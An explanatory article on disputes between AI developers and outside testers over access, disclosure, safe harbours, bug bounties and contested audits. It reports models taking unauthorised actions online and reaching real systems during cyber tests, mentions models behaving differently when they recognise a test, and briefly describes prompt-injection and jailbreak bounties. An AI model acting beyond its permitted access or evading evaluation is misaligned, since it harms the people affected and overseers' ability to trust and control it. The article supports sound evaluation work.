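# Conflicts between AI developers and independent testers over access, disclosure and findings

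## Who tests AI models from outside, and what they and the developers want

Independent testers of AI models are people not employed by the developer, the company that trains a model and controls access to it. Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Developers run their own tests and usually report them in a document called a system card. Outsiders test the same models to check those reports, look for failures the developer missed, or tell customers what they are buying.

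A crash-test laboratory can buy a car and wreck it, but a language model usually runs on the developer's computers, and outside testers reach it through an account that the developer can restrict or close. Deeper testing needs the developer's help, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as a result, AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The comparison is hard to dispute, though many of the paper's nearly fifty authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and so have a stake in more of it being done.

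### Four kinds of tester

Most testers have the same access as any customer. Academics, security researchers and journalists sign up, question the model and publish the results, without needing an invitation or approval. But the terms of use they accept at sign-up may forbid the probing that uncovers failures. Researchers who probe anyway risk a closed account or a legal threat, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* A safe harbour is meant to remove these risks by promising that good-faith testers will not be sued (a legal safe harbour) or lose their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

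Developers also invite a few nonprofits and firms to test their models, often before release (a pre-deployment evaluation). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people overseeing them. SecureBio measures how much a model knows about dangerous biology. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is a newer entrant. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will lead a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each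 expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Developers sometimes invite outsiders to review tests rather than run them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company instead asked outside assessors to criticise its method and results over several weeks, then published which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others. This review was useful, but the assessors were judging an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run. METR has been careful about the word "audit" for a similar reason. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal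 pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

Governments also test models through public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which work by arrangement with developers and sometimes examine models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. However, government testers do not always control the tests they take part in. In a 2025 joint exercise among national institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

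Benchmark makers build fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models. Some are academics, and others are companies or nonprofits. They overlap with the other groups of testers, since SecureBio's virology test and METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete are both benchmarks. Developers quote good scores when they launch a model, which gives benchmarks a commercial importance that other tests lack. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and neglect matters such as how often a model writes insecure software. Benchmark makers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a score means little if the developer trained the model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies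 often decline to promise that they will not train on evaluation data.

### Access, disclosure and findings

Disputes about access concern what a tester may examine, how deeply and for how long. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) or the probabilities it assigns to words, or other options, such as fine-tuning the model with further training or testing a version without safeguards. White-box access lets the tester inspect and alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). Each level can reveal behaviour that the previous one leaves hidden. Usage varies a little. Brundage and colleagues, for example, put fine-tuning and safeguard-free versions in a separate category,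 "outside-the-box", together with training data, source code and company documents.

Developers rarely give outside testers deep access, but some have. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions both with and without safety measures, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought directly. Promises of access also cause disputes. In November 2026, after OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

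Disputes over disclosure are about who decides what the public reads. Invited testers normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learn without permission. A developer may also hold a publication veto, which lets it block a whole report, or a right of redaction, which lets it remove particular passages. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted an October 2026 review of its risk report by three METR researchers, but the review states that Anthropic made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI offered embedded evaluators in 2026 are largely about which of these powers the developer keeps.

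According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, and it is usually unclear whether those assessors are allowed to discuss the work.

Test results can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built, and that good tests are hard to build. Much depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester who elicits badly will report that a dangerous ability is missing when the model has it. Even careful red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, shows only that a model can behave at least as badly as the worst behaviour found, and it may be capable of worse. A report that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence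 than one that finds serious problems, and it is weaker still when the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

These disputes affect one another. A developer that withholds a model's chain of thought from a tester can later object that the tester misread the model's intentions, and readers who see the conclusion without the evidence cannot tell whose argument is stronger.

### Why developers set limits

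The most obvious reason for developers to withhold information is competition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing power and training among the things the company cannot publish. A rival could copy a training method described in a safety report. A company that believes AI is moving too fast also has a safety reason to withhold such details, since publishing them could speed up other developers. But the same argument could be used to withhold almost anything a company would prefer to keep quiet.

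Attackers also read safety reports, and they can use a precise account of how a tester got past a safeguard to do the same. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk as a legitimate reason for secrecy, but say it falls far short of explaining all the gaps in current reporting.

Deeper access raises greater security concerns. Whoever obtains a model's weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards, so every outside organisation with sensitive access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used it heavily on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes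 the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

The models themselves can be a hazard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as such tests require, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate case at the UK institute, testers deliberately gave a model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, but they show why a developer might hesitate to give a model without safeguards to an organisation whose security it does not control.

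Finally, a test can misrepresent the product. An early snapshot, or a version without safeguards, may behave in ways that customers will never see, and careless reporters may attribute that behavior to the version on sale. OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Such reviews can improve a report. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments led them to clarify wording and improve some of their methodology, but did not change their conclusions. Developers also cause some of the errors themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, or update the model in the middle of an evaluation, without telling the testers.

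### Why testers object

The testers' first complaint is that secrecy prevents anyone from checking results. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An evaluator who reads confidential evidence and says the risk is low is therefore giving a judgement, which other researchers cannot improve on without seeing what it was based on.

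Brundage and colleagues trust confidential review more. Financial auditors read private accounts and publish conclusions that investors rely on, and an AI auditor could likewise read an unredacted report and vouch that the redactions were reasonable. Which view is right depends on the claim. A trusted auditor can privately settle factual questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or secured its model weights as it said. Cotra has the stronger argument on loss of control, where experts still disagree about what would count as evidence.

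The other complaint concerns incentives. A tester that wants to examine a company's next model before release needs that company's permission, even while writing about its current model. A harsh report may embarrass the company, which can respond by granting a shorter test, shallower access or none, or by choosing a more agreeable tester. Testers can foresee this without being threatened. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access, even where nobody censors anything.

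Testers who refuse a developer's money can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR takes no funding from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones, but it relies on them for access and for large amounts of free model use. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. An assessor's findings could still affect whether it gets another contract. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that is hard to meet for anyone whose job is studying that company's models. Anthropic is also paying Accenture to evaluate it, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

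Personal ties add to the suspicion. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI was married to a man who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to judge its models.

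It is hard to know how much all this distorts testers' reports, because readers can't tell a softened report from one whose findings were mild to begin with. There is some evidence that testers resist pressure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR could say this only because it had secured the right to disclose redactions.

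### What one clause can change

Suppose that a developer, Corvid, hires a laboratory, Tern, to test a new model. Both companies are invented, and so is their contract:

> 1. Corvid will give Tern access to the model for three weeks before release.
> 2. Tern will keep Corvid's confidential information and the terms of this agreement secret.
> 3. Tern may publish its findings only with Corvid's prior written approval.

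Tern finds that the model, when asked to break into a simulated bank network, succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts. It sends Corvid a draft report, but Corvid never replies, which counts as a refusal under clause 3. Corvid launches the model with a system card that accurately states that outside experts tested it. Clause 2 prevents Tern from explaining why no report followed.

Under a different clause 3, Tern could publish after giving Corvid thirty days to mark trade secrets and attack instructions, which Tern would remove. If Corvid didn't respond, Tern could still publish. The public would learn about the 4 successes in 20, probably without the method, and Corvid could publish a reply if it thought the test was unfair.

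The harm grows over many tests. Suppose ten laboratories work under the original clause and four of them find a serious problem. Corvid approves all six clean reports but only one of the four that report a problem. Readers of the seven published reports would put the rate of serious problems at about 14 percent when it was 40, even though every published report is accurate. A laboratory that foresees this may also tone down its draft to get approval, and then readers learn less than the testers know even from the approved reports.

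In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, a tester may use its own work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and is "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt is less strict. Most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and they do not cover non-commercial research results from a publicly available version. OpenAI has reviewed several reports that were then published, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the o1 model and one by the security firm Irregular. These show that OpenAI has approved some publications, but not how often it refuses, because a report that fails to win approval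 leaves no public record.

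## Legal and account protection for uninvited testers: the 2024 safe harbour proposal

Uninvited testers are bound only by the ordinary terms of use, which let a developer close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to give up both powers over people who test in good faith. Since then, more developers have promised not to sue than have promised not to close accounts, although closed accounts were the harm that testers had actually suffered.

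### Seven developers' rules in early 2024

The proposal began by comparing the public policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi), Midjourney (which makes an image generator) and Cohere (which sells models to businesses). All seven published a usage policy, a list of things that customers may not do with the model. Besides criminal uses, these policies commonly forbid prompts that draw out hate speech, misinformation or abusive images, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it for hate speech, which breaks the usage policy. That also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can end the account or go to court.

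OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security holes, such as a way into another customer's account. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, which weakens the promise for anyone whose findings embarrass the company. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if testers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour. OpenAI went furthest, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in January 2024 after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. They had emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research, and got no reply.

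The companies also revealed little about how they punished breaches. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement in any detail, only Google and Inflection gave users some kind of reason for a penalty, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They describe only one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, who tested whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images and published the results with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in January 2024. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users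 from returning. In its terms, Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A company has reason to discourage infringement, but researchers test whether a model reproduces copyrighted images by trying to generate them.

Southen is also one of the proposal's 23 authors. The authors withheld details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can examine only one case and cannot tell how common such cases were.

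### Research that testers avoid

Longpre and colleagues argue that these bans mostly harm researchers who are never banned. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a kind of test, then keep within the same limits. Some choose milder problems, such as harmful text instead of disturbing images. Others share a flaw only with close contacts because nobody has told them what they may publish, so the wider field cannot check the finding or defend against it. In a talk also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers outside elite circles worry about future jobs at the companies as well as their accounts.

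This chilling effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone whom fear had deterred from safety research altogether. They give no count of abandoned projects. They observe that testing clustered on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without risking an account. That pattern fits their argument, though Llama 2 also attracted researchers because it let them study a model's internals.

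### What US law forbids

A tester who breaks a developer's terms has broken a contract. The developer can end the contract and could try to claim damages, but it would have to show a loss. Researchers have worried more about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. If a company's terms of service defined what counts as authorised, every customer who broke them would risk liability under the Act.

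American courts have mostly moved away from that reading. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination using false profiles would not violate the Act by breaking the sites' terms. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him even though he misused it. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. An earlier appeals ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), went against a company that kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. A tester with a working account is therefore in a much safer position than one who returns under a new name after a ban.

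In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. To qualify, researchers must use a computer only to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw, work in a way meant to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy helps someone who finds a hole in a login page, but it is less clear that it helps someone who finds that a chatbot gives worse advice to women, since that is hardly a security flaw. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a developer can still sue, and the Department can change it.

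Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. AI software is also under copyright, and a developer could argue that its safety filter is such a lock and that a jailbreak bypasses it. A filter that blocks certain answers does not clearly control access to the software, but a researcher might have to pay a lawyer to make that point.

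Section 1201 allows exemptions, and security researchers already had one when Jonathan Weiss petitioned in June 2023 for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the US Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety. The Librarian of Congress, who decides these requests on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, refused the AI exemption in October 2024. The stated reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. The Librarian reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

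That reasoning disappointed the petition's supporters, but it fits the evidence that Longpre and colleagues gathered. They describe several closed accounts but no case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. Their closest example is from *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI. In early 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in the suit and accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. Although OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, not pursuing an academic, a researcher could reasonably conclude that a developer might one day call unusual prompts hacking.

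### The two promises

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action against anyone conducting good faith research" who follows its disclosure rules. It would bring no claim under the DMCA and would treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA. It would also waive any conflicting terms of use, "but only for the limited purpose of your model research". If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work had been done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

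The technical safe harbour covers accounts, and its central commitment is weaker than that of the legal safe harbour. The developer would "make all reasonable efforts to not penalize user accounts engaged in good faith research" and would not restrict research for being "against the interests of our company". It would also offer an access programme with independent and timely review, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

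In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer lists, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service, harm its users or look at other people's data. Within those limits, they could investigate any behaviour of the model, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids. This breadth is the main difference between the proposal and the safe harbours that already existed for security research.

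Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. Producing some kinds of images is a crime in many places, even when done to test a safeguard, and no company can waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to issue guidelines or pass statutes for such cases.

### One test, from first prompt to publication

Suppose a sociologist suspects that a chatbot made by Corvid, the invented developer, discriminates between job applicants. She writes 500 pairs of CVs, identical except for the name, which is typical of white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other, and asks the chatbot to score them. Employers ask chatbots to do this every day. She probably hasn't broken the terms of use, bypassed any technical protection or exceeded her authorised access, so she doesn't need a safe harbour yet.

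The scores differ, and she wants to know why. She breaks the usage policy by using a jailbreak to see whether the chatbot will give openly racist reasons. *Van Buren* gives her a good defence to a CFAA claim, since she is using her own valid account. The Justice Department's policy may not cover her, because bias is not a security flaw. The failed petition would have settled any doubt about section 1201. Without it, she has to rely on the weakness of the argument that a jailbreak circumvents an access control. A legal safe harbour would be valuable here, because Corvid would have waived all these claims in advance.

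Corvid's monitoring software then flags the racist output and closes her account. None of the legal protections described so far would restore it. The Justice Department's policy covers only prosecution, and a promise not to sue leaves Corvid free to refuse her as a customer. Corvid's terms probably allow it to do so without giving a reason. Only the technical safe harbour would help, by letting her appeal and restoring her account if she won. If she opens a second account under another name, her case becomes more like *Power Ventures* and her claim to good faith becomes weaker.

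She still has her saved results and can write them up. Under the proposal, she would report the problem to Corvid, wait out the agreed period and then publish, whether or not Corvid agreed with her. Without a safe harbour, she can still publish, but her methods section would describe, under her own name, how she broke Corvid's terms. She also cannot rerun the test if a reviewer asks for more data or Corvid says it has fixed the problem. For many researchers, losing the ability to rerun tests would matter more than the risk of a lawsuit.

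### Whether attackers would claim the shelter

A promise not to penalise researchers gives attackers a reason to pose as researchers. Corvid sees only the prompts, and a request for nerve agent instructions looks much the same whether it comes from a chemist checking the safeguards or from someone who wants to make one.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people do, not who they claim to be. Someone who breaks the law, harms users or releases a dangerous flaw without first reporting it would lose the protection, and a court could judge that afterwards. The idea comes from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media platforms. Their answer is a good one for lawsuits, because a developer that promises not to sue honest testers can still sue everyone else, and an attacker would struggle to show that he had reported the flaw he was exploiting.

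Judging testers' conduct after the fact works less well for account protection. Developers close accounts partly to stop misuse while it is happening, and a judgement three months later is too late if the user already has harmful instructions. The proposal accepts that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour. It suggests that universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power, could vet testers and issue them with access keys. If someone misused a key, the developer could trace it to the organisation that had approved them. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for academics who study Meta's social media data.

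Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the developer in advance, giving their names, institutions, timetable and the forbidden topics they intend to explore. When the developer's software flagged an account, the developer would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. For a registered researcher, it would check whether the institution was recognised, whether the prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. It could still suspend the researcher, but it would have to explain why, and the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

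Registration would probably deter most impostors, but it favours people with institutional backing. Southen is listed on the proposal without an affiliation, so the scheme might not have protected the one tester whose suspension it describes. Vetting also cannot guarantee that a key stays with the person who received it; METR's access key, for example, was stolen in 2026. The authors called for more evidence on these trade-offs and a fuller answer to their critics.

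### What developers offer in 2026

An open letter supporting the proposal eventually drew more than 350 signatures, but few policy changes followed. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. A month later, Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what should happen once a tester has found a problem. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept reports of safety problems and offer a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

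In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt, the nearest thing to the legal promise proposed in 2024 (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite hackers to report flaws, often for a reward called a bug bounty, and does not develop leading models itself. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include the sociologist's work. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue over such research or report the researcher, and exempts the work from conflicting terms of use "on a limited basis". HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw the protection retroactively.

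HackerOne's AI safe harbour meets most of the demands that Longpre and colleagues made about lawsuits, but it contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open and no appeals process. Customers also have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes.

The developers' programmes mostly treat security bugs and unsafe answers separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* compared several of these programmes in July 2025. The table combines its entries for Google and Meta with the 2024 survey and newer pages from the other companies.

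| Company | Security bugs | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Rewarded | Outside the bug bounty; reports go to a separate email address | Yes, for vulnerability research that Anthropic judges to be in good faith |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Rewarded | Some abuse and safety risks rewarded; jailbreaks only in private programmes | None in the safety bounty's announcement; in 2024 OpenAI's safe harbour included "academic model safety research" |
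| Google, July 2025 | Rewarded | Some attacks on models accepted; jailbreaks excluded | None found in 2024 |
| Meta, July 2025 | Rewarded, including leaks of training data | Excluded | In 2024, for security research that Meta judged to be in good faith |
| xAI, early 2026 | Rewarded | Reports go to a safety email address | None in its security contact file |

Anthropic's wording has changed little since Longpre and colleagues criticised it. Its previous disclosure policy explicitly excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Its policy of May 2026 protects researchers who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and places "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations" out of scope. The company welcomes reports of such problems by email, but the safe harbour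 protects only research that follows the policy, so a tester who jailbreaks Claude cannot be sure of qualifying.

Some developers also limit when researchers can publish their findings. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them to reveal nothing about a vulnerability, even that it exists, until they have "written confirmation from us". Its policy refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines and sets no deadline of its own for giving that confirmation. OpenAI's first bug bounty, which opened in 2023, also required researchers to wait for permission, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company aimed to grant it within 90 days.

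OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, goes further than the others in paying for problems that are not security holes. For instance, it rewards people who show that hidden text on a web page can hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's private information, if the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes general jailbreaks because, OpenAI says, many only make a model use rude language or repeat something that a search engine would find. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it could take specific steps to fix them. The sociologist might meet the first condition, but bias spread across thousands of answers rarely has a specific fix.

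xAI's terms are the barest. Its contact file offers up to $20,000 for a critical security bug, tells researchers that they take part at their own risk, and limits what they can recover from the company to $200. For jailbreaks it gives only an email address.

A company can have good reasons not to pay for jailbreaks. They are easy to produce in large numbers, and reviewers would have to sort the dangerous ones from the trivial. The company could still promise not to sue or ban people who report them. But developers often set rewards and legal protection in the same document, so a limit on one can become a limit on the other. Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's announcement and xAI's contact file contain no promise to keep a good-faith tester's account open.

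Developers do pay for the jailbreaks that worry them most, but under closer control. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards across many dangerous requests, to researchers who applied to take part. In 2026 it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get past the cybersecurity safeguards of its Fable 5 model. OpenAI runs a similar bounty for biological risks, in which researchers must apply and accepted applicants sign an NDA. These programmes permit outsiders to look for some of the most dangerous flaws, but researchers who join OpenAI's give up the freedom to publish without asking, which is the uninvited tester's main advantage.

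## Disputed tests of products already on sale: legal research tools and election answers

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a product without the developer's permission and publish the results, though the developer may suspend the account. The developer can then reply that the tester examined an old version, a different product, or the right model with the wrong settings. This reply is sometimes correct, but outsiders struggle to judge it because the developer knows how the product is built and the tester often doesn't.

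Amazon made this argument in January 2019, after Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Amazon's product, Rekognition, made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misjudged about 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud business, answered that the researchers had used an outdated version. He added that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, and that Amazon advised police to accept only matches with 99 percent confidence. Buolamwini replied that Amazon sold the gender feature too. Wood's argument weakened the audit as evidence about police searches, but it didn't explain the errors in the gender feature.

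### The wrong Thomson Reuters product

By 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant companies in American legal research, were selling AI tools built on retrieval-augmented generation. These tools search a legal database for relevant documents and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Both companies advertised the method as a remedy for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 legal questions to the tools. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, registered the questions in advance so nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools had failed.

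The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared two different kinds of product. Lexis+ AI searches cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, searches only a library of guides, templates and articles by the company's own lawyers. AI-Assisted Research, part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, was a closer match to Lexis+ AI, but the company sold it to law firms and did not offer it for academic research. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from the researchers for access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead.

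Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI 18 percent. The legal technology site LawNext (2024) reported that critics called this a comparison of apples and oranges. LawNext also found that the researchers had twice quoted Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, as saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Dahn was talking about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. In one of the study's examples, Ask Practical Law AI explained why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling, although she had joined the majority. A law firm's knowledge officer asked the Westlaw tool the same question and got a correct answer.

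Emily Colbert, a senior vice-president at Thomson Reuters, wrote that the company had never meant Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions outside its library. She said the company had seen the paper a few days before publication, recommended the Westlaw tool and provided access to it. She did not mention the three refused requests. Magesh and colleagues say they got access after releasing their results. On either account, they got it after they had finished testing in April.

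Her explanation accounts well for the questions that Ask Practical Law AI failed to answer, but not for some of its false answers. When the researchers asked whether people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas, the tool answered yes. But the article it cited from its own Practical Law library reported that the Fifth Circuit had found the federal ban on such people possessing guns unconstitutional.

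### How the study counted hallucinations

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "no" is a hallucination, and so is "yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A refusal or a "yes" without a citation is incomplete. A "yes" with a citation to the 2015 marriage ruling is accurate.

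LexisNexis used "hallucination" more narrowly. It promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard while citing a real case for the opposite of what the court decided. Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position" and that LexisNexis's own analysis showed a much lower rate. The wider definition is more useful to lawyers, because they can catch an invented case by looking it up but have to read a real one to find that the tool misstated it. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

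Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen their grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with them 85 percent of the time.

### The revised results

Once they had access, the researchers put the same questions to the Westlaw tool in late May and revised the paper in June. The last column of the table below, calculated from the other three, shows how often a tool was wrong when it gave a complete answer.

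| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Colbert had been "confident the results will be positive". The critics were right that the choice of product mattered, since the Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. One of its answers had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Length was part of the problem, since the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for a false statement. All three tools still hallucinated less than OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers tested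 without a legal database.

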